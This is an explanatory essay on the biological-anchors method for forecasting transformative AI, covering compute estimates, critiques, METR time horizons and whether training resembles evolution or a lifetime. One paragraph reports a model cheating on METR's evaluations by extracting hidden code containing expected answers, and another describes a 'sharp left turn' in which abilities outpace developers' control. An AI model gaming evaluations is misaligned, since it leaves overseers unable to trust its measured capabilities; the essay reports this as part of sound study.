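Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 would put the total between 10^22 and 10^26. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated the training compute of many large models. Developers rarely publish these figures, so some of the estimates are rough.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Number of lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
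| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Training runs passed the lifetime figure in 2022. GPT-4's training used as much computation as 20 lifetimes, and the model could state more facts than any person, but it couldn't do most people's jobs. This rules out the simplest version of the lifetime argument, in which a machine given as much computation as a child's brain learns what a child learns. Underestimating the brain's computation can't easily explain the failure, because Grok 4's training used five times as much as a lifetime requires even at the top of Carlsmith's range.

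Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, had already argued for a larger budget. GPT-3 had read as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it learned much less from each page. Babies may also start with assumptions about faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. Cotra also cited a comparison in which human inventions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy or other resources to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore set her central estimate for this anchor at 10^27 FLOP, or a thousand lifetimes, which is twice what Grok 4's training used.

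### What would it cost to rerun evolution?

At the other extreme, engineers could repeat evolution's search on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how fast that computer would have to be. They counted only nervous systems, since engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. This greatly lowers the estimate, because the world contains more than 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms but only about 10^19 insects.

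If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom added a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. It must therefore simulate

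10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34

seconds of a single neuron's activity every second. The cost of each depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per simulated second | Speed needed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of many neurons together | 1 to 10 per neuron | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
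| Detailed model that divides the neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is 1,000 times too low. It would require a neuron model that needs only 0.001 FLOP per second, and they mention no such model.

When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as fast. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, which would just about reach the printed low end of 10^31 FLOP per second. Computers would still be 1,000 times too slow for the corrected low end of 10^34.

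#### What could lower or raise the cost

Evolution is inefficient from an engineer's point of view. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. In very dangerous environments, most animals die before they can benefit from learning, so selection for intelligence is weak there. Engineers can avoid these inefficiencies. They might also be able to judge a candidate with a short test instead of simulating its whole life.

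Shulman and Bostrom don't know how much these improvements would reduce the computation needed to repeat evolution. They consider reductions of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude all possible, so repeating evolution could become feasible soon or not for centuries.

The estimate also leaves out the computing power needed to simulate the animals' environment. Evolution took place in a real environment, but a computer has to simulate one. Simulating chess positions or mathematical problems would take little computing power, but simulating a world accurate down to its particles would take an infeasible amount. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, though nobody has shown that an environment simple enough to run with little computing power can produce general intelligence.

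### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra combined several such estimates into a forecast. She wanted to know how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one powerful enough to speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold. For most of her anchors, she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to do what a person would do in one second. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A typical network with this value of F would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8, based on trends in existing networks.

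H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra thought that the ability to learn new skills quickly might also have a long horizon, because natural selection acted on it over whole generations.

With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the formula gives

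10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

This is close to her median for long horizons, 10^38, which also reflects her uncertainty about each input. The table lists all six anchors and the probability she gave each.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
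| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after about five years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about one year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done | 10^41 | 10% |
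| None of these | Training takes more than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10^28 here instead of 10^27 because Cotra reduced the probability of totals below 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model or at least made a fortune from a weaker one.

#### Genome size as a number of parameters

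The genome anchor substantially changes only one part of the long-horizon estimate, the parameter count. Cotra replaced 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, which her source gives as the number of bytes in the human genome. This is 400,000 times fewer, and since 400,000^0.8 is about 30,000, the training compute falls by more than four orders of magnitude.

She reasoned that evolution searched compact genomes, each of which produces a large brain, rather than all possible brains. Engineers might be able to do the same. But an ordinary network's parameters are its finished connections, and a genome doesn't list a brain's connections. The anchor applies directly only if training adjusts a short description that generates the large network, as in Shuvaev and colleagues' compression experiments. Their image-recognition networks lost accuracy even at far milder compression than the factor of 400,000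 that this anchor requires.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything like that. She found another interpretation more plausible, in which the genome indicates how much of a network's training must involve long horizons, and the rest is short-horizon training, which takes less computation.

She also suggested a test based on the mouse, which has about as much DNA as a person. If genome size determined the cost of training, a mouse-sized model that picks up new video games as quickly as people do would have cost only two or three million dollars to train in 2020, but nobody had trained one. Machines such as Astra have since learned unfamiliar games, but their training runs were far larger, so they don't support the anchor.

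The exact size of the genome matters little here. Counting only the 63 megabytes that selection protects lowers the estimate about sevenfold, but Cotra was already uncertain about the number of parameters by three orders of magnitude in each direction.

#### The evolution anchor is 10^41, not 10^45

Cotra assumed that nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, and that our average ancestor over that time resembled a nematode, a tiny worm. Some 10^21 nematodes are alive at any moment, and she put each at 10^4 FLOP per second. The total is

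10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the figure as 10^45. This appears to be a slip, because both Cotra's calculation and her stated median give 10^41.

Shulman and Bostrom's count gives nearly the same total. Simulating their 10^25 neurons over a billion years, at 1 FLOP per second each, would take about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The agreement depends heavily on how detailed the simulated neurons are, since their most detailed neuron model would make the total ten billion times higher.

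*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could have supported. The upper limit is 2 × 10^40 FLOP if living things did as much computation per unit of energy as the whole human body, and 6 × 10^40 FLOP if they did as much as the human brain alone. Both limits are below Cotra's estimate, but only by a factor of two to five, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The limits also assume that the average organism computes no more efficiently than a person.

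#### Is that enough to be an upper limit?

Cotra gave a 90% probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Machines had already learned to recognize objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game *StarCraft II* at a professional level, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which by her estimate is less computation than evolution performed in a second. She added that population sizes depend on how many animals an environment can feed, so evolution probably involved many more animals than its search required.

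Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but he thought the anchors were useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive, though not for predicting the date.

The evolution anchor is less secure as an upper limit than this suggests. It includes the computation of nervous systems but not of the simulated environment. Ahuja and Schmidt first set out to study this omission but found it too hard to make progress on. The anchor also assumes that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. Cotra noted that, for the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. Still, anyone who is certain that AI needs more than 10^41 FLOP has to explain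 why engineers would do worse than blind selection.

### Do brains and machines use computation in the same way?

Cotra's report gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI sooner and rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*.

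Yudkowsky's main objection is that a brain and a machine can use the same resource very differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers obviously use power differently. He argues that brains and machines also use computation differently, so an amount that is enough for a brain may be far too little for one program and far more than another needs. How much a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and we can't learn from biology which algorithms people will discover or when.

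Because machines might be less efficient than brains, Cotra compared human inventions with their natural equivalents and then added an order of magnitude to the brain's speed. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports a weakness that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found in this correction. Most of the comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given about the same correction 20 years earlier or later. Schneider-Joseph cites a correction of 2.5 orders of magnitude, more than Cotra finally used, but his point applies to a correction of any size.

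Yudkowsky also attacked the way the report treats better algorithms. Cotra assumed that the computation required for a given task halves every two to three years, which implies about three or four halvings in the ten years before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's corresponding challenge, which *Bio Anchors* reproduces, is to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the methods of 2006. Researchers had barely started to train networks with many layers in 2006, and it's hard to believe that 16 times the hardware would have made up for that.

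The challenge shows that new methods can do things that older ones can't do with any realistic amount of computing power. It also suggests that the steady halving understates progress on hard tasks, and later data support this.

### Wrong growth rates, mostly untested anchors

In his 2026 review, Alexander asks why Cotra's forecast looks about 20 years too late even though many of its assumptions held up. He relies on John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from Epoch AI.

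The comparison uses "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. Algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the assumed 1.3 times. Physical computing power also grew somewhat faster than they had assumed, at 3.6 times a year, which matches their figure for effective compute only by coincidence.

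Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source tracked the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That computation fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly measure progress toward something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on ones like AlexNet's, where the easy gains were already gone.

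Small differences in annual growth compound quickly. The table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it started at 10^23 FLOP in 2020, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, and grew at a constant rate.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
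| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates are not forecasts, because growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. Cotra expected it to slow down as spending on training approached a limit, which is partly why her median was as late as 2052. But the table shows separately how errors in the growth rate and in the anchor affect the date. The higher growth rate makes the medium-horizon date ten years earlier. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves it by less than two years at the lower rate and by one year at the higher rate. When Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate was 2030.

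The anchors themselves have hardly been tested. At the higher rate, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is more than the lifetime anchor's median, so the absence of transformative AI is evidence against that anchor, though Cotra had given it only 5% weight. It is still only a hundredth of the short-horizon median. The arrival of transformative AI around 2030 would be compatible with the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, but it wouldn't show that any of them describes the computing power AI needs.

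#### Nematodes and averages

Alexander defends the anchors partly because the extreme ones cancel out. The anchor he finds most plausible, based on the brain with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the middle, and he says that dropping the others barely changes the result.

Some critics reply that this doesn't defend the method. If it produces an estimate based almost entirely on worms, they argue, we should suspect its other estimates too, even if a silly high figure happens to balance a silly low one. If a government's economist gave some weight to an economic miracle and some to the end of the world, the government wouldn't trust the rest of his forecast just because the average looked sensible.

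The complaint about worms is partly unfair. Cotra uses living nematodes to represent early ancestors that were about as small and perhaps as numerous, and doesn't claim that nematodes themselves contributed to human evolution. But the number of such animals shows how much computation took place, not how much evolution needed to produce a brain. The critics are right that averaging the estimates can't fix this. Averaging reduces error when several estimates measure the same thing and their errors are independent, but nobody knows whether any of these estimates measures the right thing.

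They also dispute Alexander's claim that methods have not changed greatly since 2020. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander sees this change as a kink in a mostly smooth trend. The critics see it as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, but some of them doubt that it matters much in the long run, because long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person.

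### What time horizons add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress without reference to brains. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks.

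Alexander uses METR's results to judge Cotra's horizons. Because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, he considers the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, ruled out. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience that training needs before it gives useful feedback, while METR's is the length of the tasks that the trained model can do. A model can learn mainly from short-horizon feedback, such as predicting the next word, and still complete long tasks. Cotra listed this possibility as a reason the short-horizon anchor might be right. Models that work for hours after such training are, if anything, evidence for that anchor, although developers now also train them on longer tasks.

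Time-horizon measurements have become harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

METR published an update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress continues on work that a computer can check, such as programming,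 but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, effective compute may overstate progress too, because researchers measure algorithmic gains largely on tasks with clear answers.

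### When AI speeds up its own research

Cotra's model assumed that human researchers would improve algorithms at a steady pace, which may no longer be true. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but considered that share very uncertain.

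This doubling can't go directly into the table above, because it describes scores on an index of tests, not effective compute. But if algorithmic progress sped up to a similar degree, effective compute would reach every anchor sooner, and the differences between anchors would matter even less for the date.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that the acceleration in AI R&D is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He takes the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, could be less than a year away if the trend continues.

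The public can't check most of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says it removed most of what METR had found most useful. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. It saw no sign of a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

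## Is training a machine more like evolution or more like one lifetime?

Cotra's lifetime anchor compares training with a childhood and starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while a person grows up. Her evolution anchor compares training with the search that produced brains and starts from about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude more. The choice of comparison also affects predictions unrelated to computing power. Some writers who compare training with evolution expect machines to improve in sudden jumps and end up with goals that nobody intended. Their critics reply that training is more like a lifetime of learning, so evolution gives little reason to expect either.

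Most large networks learn by **gradient descent**, which measures a network's error on some examples and then changes each weight slightly to reduce that error. A language model starts with **pre-training**, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Later it usually goes through **reinforcement learning**, in which it tries things and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

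Writers on AI risk often equate gradient descent with natural selection. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* and equates training with the learning in one lifetime. Karpathy takes a position in between, calling pre-training "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025).

| In biology | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime (Byrnes) | Pre-training as crude evolution (Karpathy) |
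|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers who write and revise the code | Pre-training |
| Genome | The weights | The code | The weights after pre-training |
| Lifetime learning | What the trained model works out while people use it | Training | Reinforcement learning and other later training |

### When would training count as evolution?

Byrnes starts with a program that learns to play *Pac-Man*. One algorithm plays the game, and another edits the first so that it plays better. Natural selection edits brains in a similar way. Byrnes thinks this similarity would extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level abilities across the board, only under three conditions:

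1. Engineers run an automated search, the outer algorithm, which finds an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work. People may not understand how the inner algorithm works or even know that it learns.
3. The inner algorithm is the finished AI and works without the outer one, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for natural selection to produce cleverer descendants.

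Byrnes doesn't expect AGI to meet all three conditions. If people design a learning algorithm and use a search only to choose a few settings, such as the number of layers, people are still the main designers. If the machine has to keep changing its weights to think through a new problem, the outer algorithm is part of the finished AI. Byrnes thinks human learning works this way, because people update what they know throughout a conversation and would be like amnesiacs without those updates.

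He prefers to compare the genome to the code for training and running the *Pac-Man* player, a lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult to the trained player. In this comparison, engineers take the place of natural selection.

#### Arguments from engineering

Byrnes first argues that engineers who copy nature don't normally copy the process of evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed generations of flying machines. People who build walking robots or try to imitate photosynthesis also study the natural version, work out the principles and test their designs.

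However, engineers do use automated search for some problems, such as recognizing a truck in a photograph, where nobody writes the rules by hand. Byrnes says that search suits algorithms that are quick to run and extremely complicated. An image classifier has to capture countless details about how things look, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a large computer, but it rests on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before will probably appear again. He adds that people invented every well-known learning algorithm directly, rather than finding it by search.

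The history has become less one-sided since he wrote. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google ran an evolutionary search over short programs and found Lion, a rule for updating a network's weights that is simpler than the usual one. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind used a network to produce the learning rule for a population of game-playing agents, and adjusted that network to make the agents learn better. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games.

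Google's search began with an existing rule, and DeepMind's engineers decided what form the learning rule could take. Byrnes could say that people still did most of the design, but he can no longer say that automated search has produced nothing that competes with human inventions.

He also argues that a search would be too slow if every candidate had to learn about the world from scratch. At one month per trial, ten years allow 120 trials in a row. If each trial shows only which of two versions is better, the search gains at most 120 bits, as much as 60 letters of DNA can hold. Engineers would surely inspect the results and fix problems themselves instead of waiting for the search.

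This argument is weaker because researchers can test designs on small models first. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the computation, so a search could compare many small models at once and scale up only the best. The search could still miss designs whose advantages appear only at a large scale.

Byrnes's last argument is that a search confined to a neural network can produce procedures that run slowly. If a machine needs to sort a list, the search has to build the sorting procedure out of operations such as matrix multiplication, while ordinary code might sort the list orders of magnitude faster. But models can now write and run code themselves, as Astra did to find its way through a maze, so they don't have to do everything inside the network.

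### Models that learn within a prompt

Language models are a difficult case for Byrnes because they can pick up a task from examples or instructions in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. Nobody programmed in this ability, which is called **in-context learning**. When GPT-3 was the newest large model, Byrnes acknowledged that an automated search had produced it. He didn't count it as an exception because GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text and could not keep building on what it learned.

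Small experiments show that in-context learning can be a real learning algorithm. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on lists of inputs and outputs that each followed a different random linear rule. When the networks received examples of a new rule, they predicted further outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such rules. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues then found weights that make one simplified layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent, and showed that small trained networks came close to this solution.

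Karpathy mentioned work like this when Patel suggested that in-context learning differs from gradient descent in the way human learning differs from natural selection. Karpathy thought a model might run a small loop of gradient descent inside its layers, but said nobody knows.

Byrnes doubted that such an ability would go far, because training for knowledge should reduce the pressure to become a good learner. A model that already knows the contents of a textbook gains nothing by learning them again. People have to learn because a human genome can't hold much knowledge about the world, whereas a language model has room for both knowledge and the ability to learn.

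In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the training data. They trained transformers to label handwritten characters. If the data contained few kinds of characters, the networks memorized them. If there were many rare kinds, and the same one often appeared several times in a sequence, the networks learned from the sequence, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary text has this pattern, since an unusual name may appear often on one page and nowhere else. When a few kinds were common and most were rare, the networks did some of both. But in 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning could fade if training went on long enough, as networks came to rely on memorized answers. Byrnes was right about the conflict, although suitable data can reduce it.

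Larger models can learn more from a prompt. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such grammar books came from their translated examples rather than their explanations.

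Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 provide evidence for both views. It worked out unfamiliar games without any retraining, which we wouldn't expect from Byrnes's account of GPT-3. But it did much better when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, so difficulty retaining what it learned was still a major limitation.

#### How much does a model take in from a prompt?

Patel suggested that models seem more intelligent within a prompt because they store more for each token (a word or part of a word) there. Meta's Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, and the version with 70 billion weights has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each one. When it reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, 35 million times as much.

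This exaggerates the difference, because the stored numbers follow entirely from the prompt and the fixed weights. Llama 3 distinguishes about 128,000 tokens, so one token can add at most

log2(128,000) ≈ 17 bits

of new information. That is about 240 times the figure for training, not 35 million times. Karpathy's own comparison doesn't depend on the exact ratio. He likens the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory.

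Current models therefore don't fully fit any column of the table. People designed the transformer and its training rule, as Byrnes's comparison requires. Gradient descent then produced a second learning process inside the network, as the comparison with evolution requires. But what a model learns through this second process usually disappears when the conversation ends.

### What does evolution supply?

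Karpathy starts his comparison with inborn abilities, such as a newborn zebra's running, and he thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is maturation. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate text from the internet. In an essay reposted by MarketNews, he presents this training as one solution to the "cold start problem", the difficulty of learning from rewards when a network can't yet do anything useful.

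Patel objected that the genome has no room for the weights of a brain. Evolution seems to supply an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pre-training both stores facts and develops circuits for skills such as in-context learning. He suspects models are held back by relying too much on the facts, and he would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". His comparison of pre-training to evolution works best for that core.

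Sutton doesn't think pre-training provides a prior. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that predicting text gives a model no way to find out whether what it said was right. Animals try things and see what happens, and nobody shows a squirrel the correct action. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would nearly understand human intelligence. He said an animal's reward is avoiding pain and gaining pleasure. This suggests that evolution mainly provides a reward and a general way of learning from it, though he said little directly about what is inborn.

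Karpathy's experience suggests that pre-training works as a prior in the practical sense that it makes later learning possible. In his early years at OpenAI, he worked on a program that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the program had little to learn from. Developers now train such programs successfully by starting with a language model. This doesn't refute Sutton's prediction that systems trained on experience alone will eventually do better, as AlphaZero did at Go.

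Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks pre-training is meant to do the work of both evolution and childhood. In the November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply. Evolution might explain this advantage in vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years, but he thinks it probably can't in mathematics and programming, which are too recent. If people also learn those quickly, they must have a better general way of learning than models do.

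People are born with that general way of learning. A learning rule is part of the built-in prior as defined here, so Sutskever's argument is about what the prior contains, not whether there is one. New skills can also draw on old ones. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that reading takes over brain areas that evolved to recognize objects, and mathematics may similarly build on an inborn sense of number and space.

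Sutskever also suggests that evolution supplies part of a **value function**, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that the move was bad before the game ends. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever infers that evolution hard-coded emotions to guide decisions. One patient is weak evidence, since brain damage rarely affects a single function. Even if Sutskever is right, the inborn part could be small, because he thinks emotions are simple compared with what people learn.

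### Does the rise of humans predict sudden jumps?

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, about 1% of the time since animals first had nervous systems, and their genomes differ only slightly. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky and others conclude that modestly improving a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do.

One version of this argument is the "sharp left turn". Natural selection slowly built a brain that then learned far faster than selection could improve it. Gradient descent might likewise produce something inside a network that learns much faster than gradient descent does. The network's abilities would then grow suddenly, perhaps too quickly for developers to control it.

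#### What each generation lost

The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a different explanation of the human case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In most species, almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only the slow changes in the genome remain. Humans began to pass on a substantial part of their learning through culture, so each generation could build on what the previous one had learned.

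Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about

2 × 6.3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 billion

updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, he concludes, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

This estimate assumes that one update of a brain equals one generation of selection, which nobody has shown. We can roughly check it against the information limits given earlier. If a person retains one bit per waking second until the age of 20 and one part in 10,000 of that enters the culture, culture gains 42,000 bits per generation from that person. That is 300,000 times Kimura's limit of 0.14 bits for selection, but only 70 times the 600 bits allowed by Hledík and colleagues' bound. Culture is faster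 in either case, and the contributions of many people add up, but Pope's factor could be much too high.

His main point is that AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large network and keep its weights, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. Since developers aren't discarding a huge amount of learning, he sees no reason to expect a similar jump from starting to keep it.

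#### Do machines already have culture?

Patel raised Pope's argument with Karpathy and suggested that models get the benefits of culture automatically, because developers can train each new model on the same text as the previous model, or on that model's output. Karpathy only partly agreed. He said language models had no real equivalent of culture, such as books they write for one another or a large store of notes they keep improving.

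The way people use models does involve some of the waste Pope describes. A model may learn a lot during a long task, but most of it disappears afterwards unless somebody saves it. Sutton points out that every child has to learn about the world again, whereas a digital mind could learn once and be copied. Patel suggested to Sutskever that copies of a model could do different jobs and combine everything they learned, which people can't do.

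A model that could do this might improve quickly, for reasons much like those Pope gives for humans. But the jump would probably be smaller, because the model would learn nothing new from many conversations and developers already train on some of them. Sutton also warned that a mind that absorbs what its copies have learned might take in something that corrupts it.

Pope allows two other ways progress could speed up sharply. AI systems could contribute more to AI research than people do, or they could seek out the data they need, for example by running their own biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the change from genetic to cultural evolution. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits the first possibility, and we can explain it without comparing training to evolution or childhood.

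#### A larger primate brain

Pope's explanation requires that human brains improved fairly smoothly. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel provided some of the best evidence for this. She developed a method of counting neurons that turns brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei, so researchers can count a small sample and multiply. In 2009, she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

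In rodents, neurons get larger as their number increases, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, brain mass grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, close to what the primate rule predicts, so Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. By the same rule, a chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons, a third as many as a human.

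The location of the neurons matters as well. An African elephant has about 257 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex.

These counts make it unlikely that humans owe their success to an unusual way of packing neurons into the brain, but they can't rule out better wiring. Humans have a duplicated gene, *SRGAP2C*, that slows the development of connections between neurons, which may give experience more time to shape them. The counts are also consistent with the argument that Pope rejects, because its supporters can say that tripling the number of neurons was the modest change that made a large difference.

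Comparing individuals helps more, because it removes some of the effect of culture. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social problems, such as copying a solution somebody showed them. This fits the view that humans gained an advantage by learning from one another, although older children would also have outperformed the chimpanzees on the other problems.

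#### Why did culture start?

People who expect jumps can accept most of this and still ask why only humans developed a culture that keeps accumulating. Chimpanzees learn some habits from one another, such as cracking nuts with stones, but their techniques hardly improve over time. Some change in the brain probably made the difference. If a small improvement can push a species past a threshold like this, a small improvement might also push a machine past a threshold, even if it is a different one.

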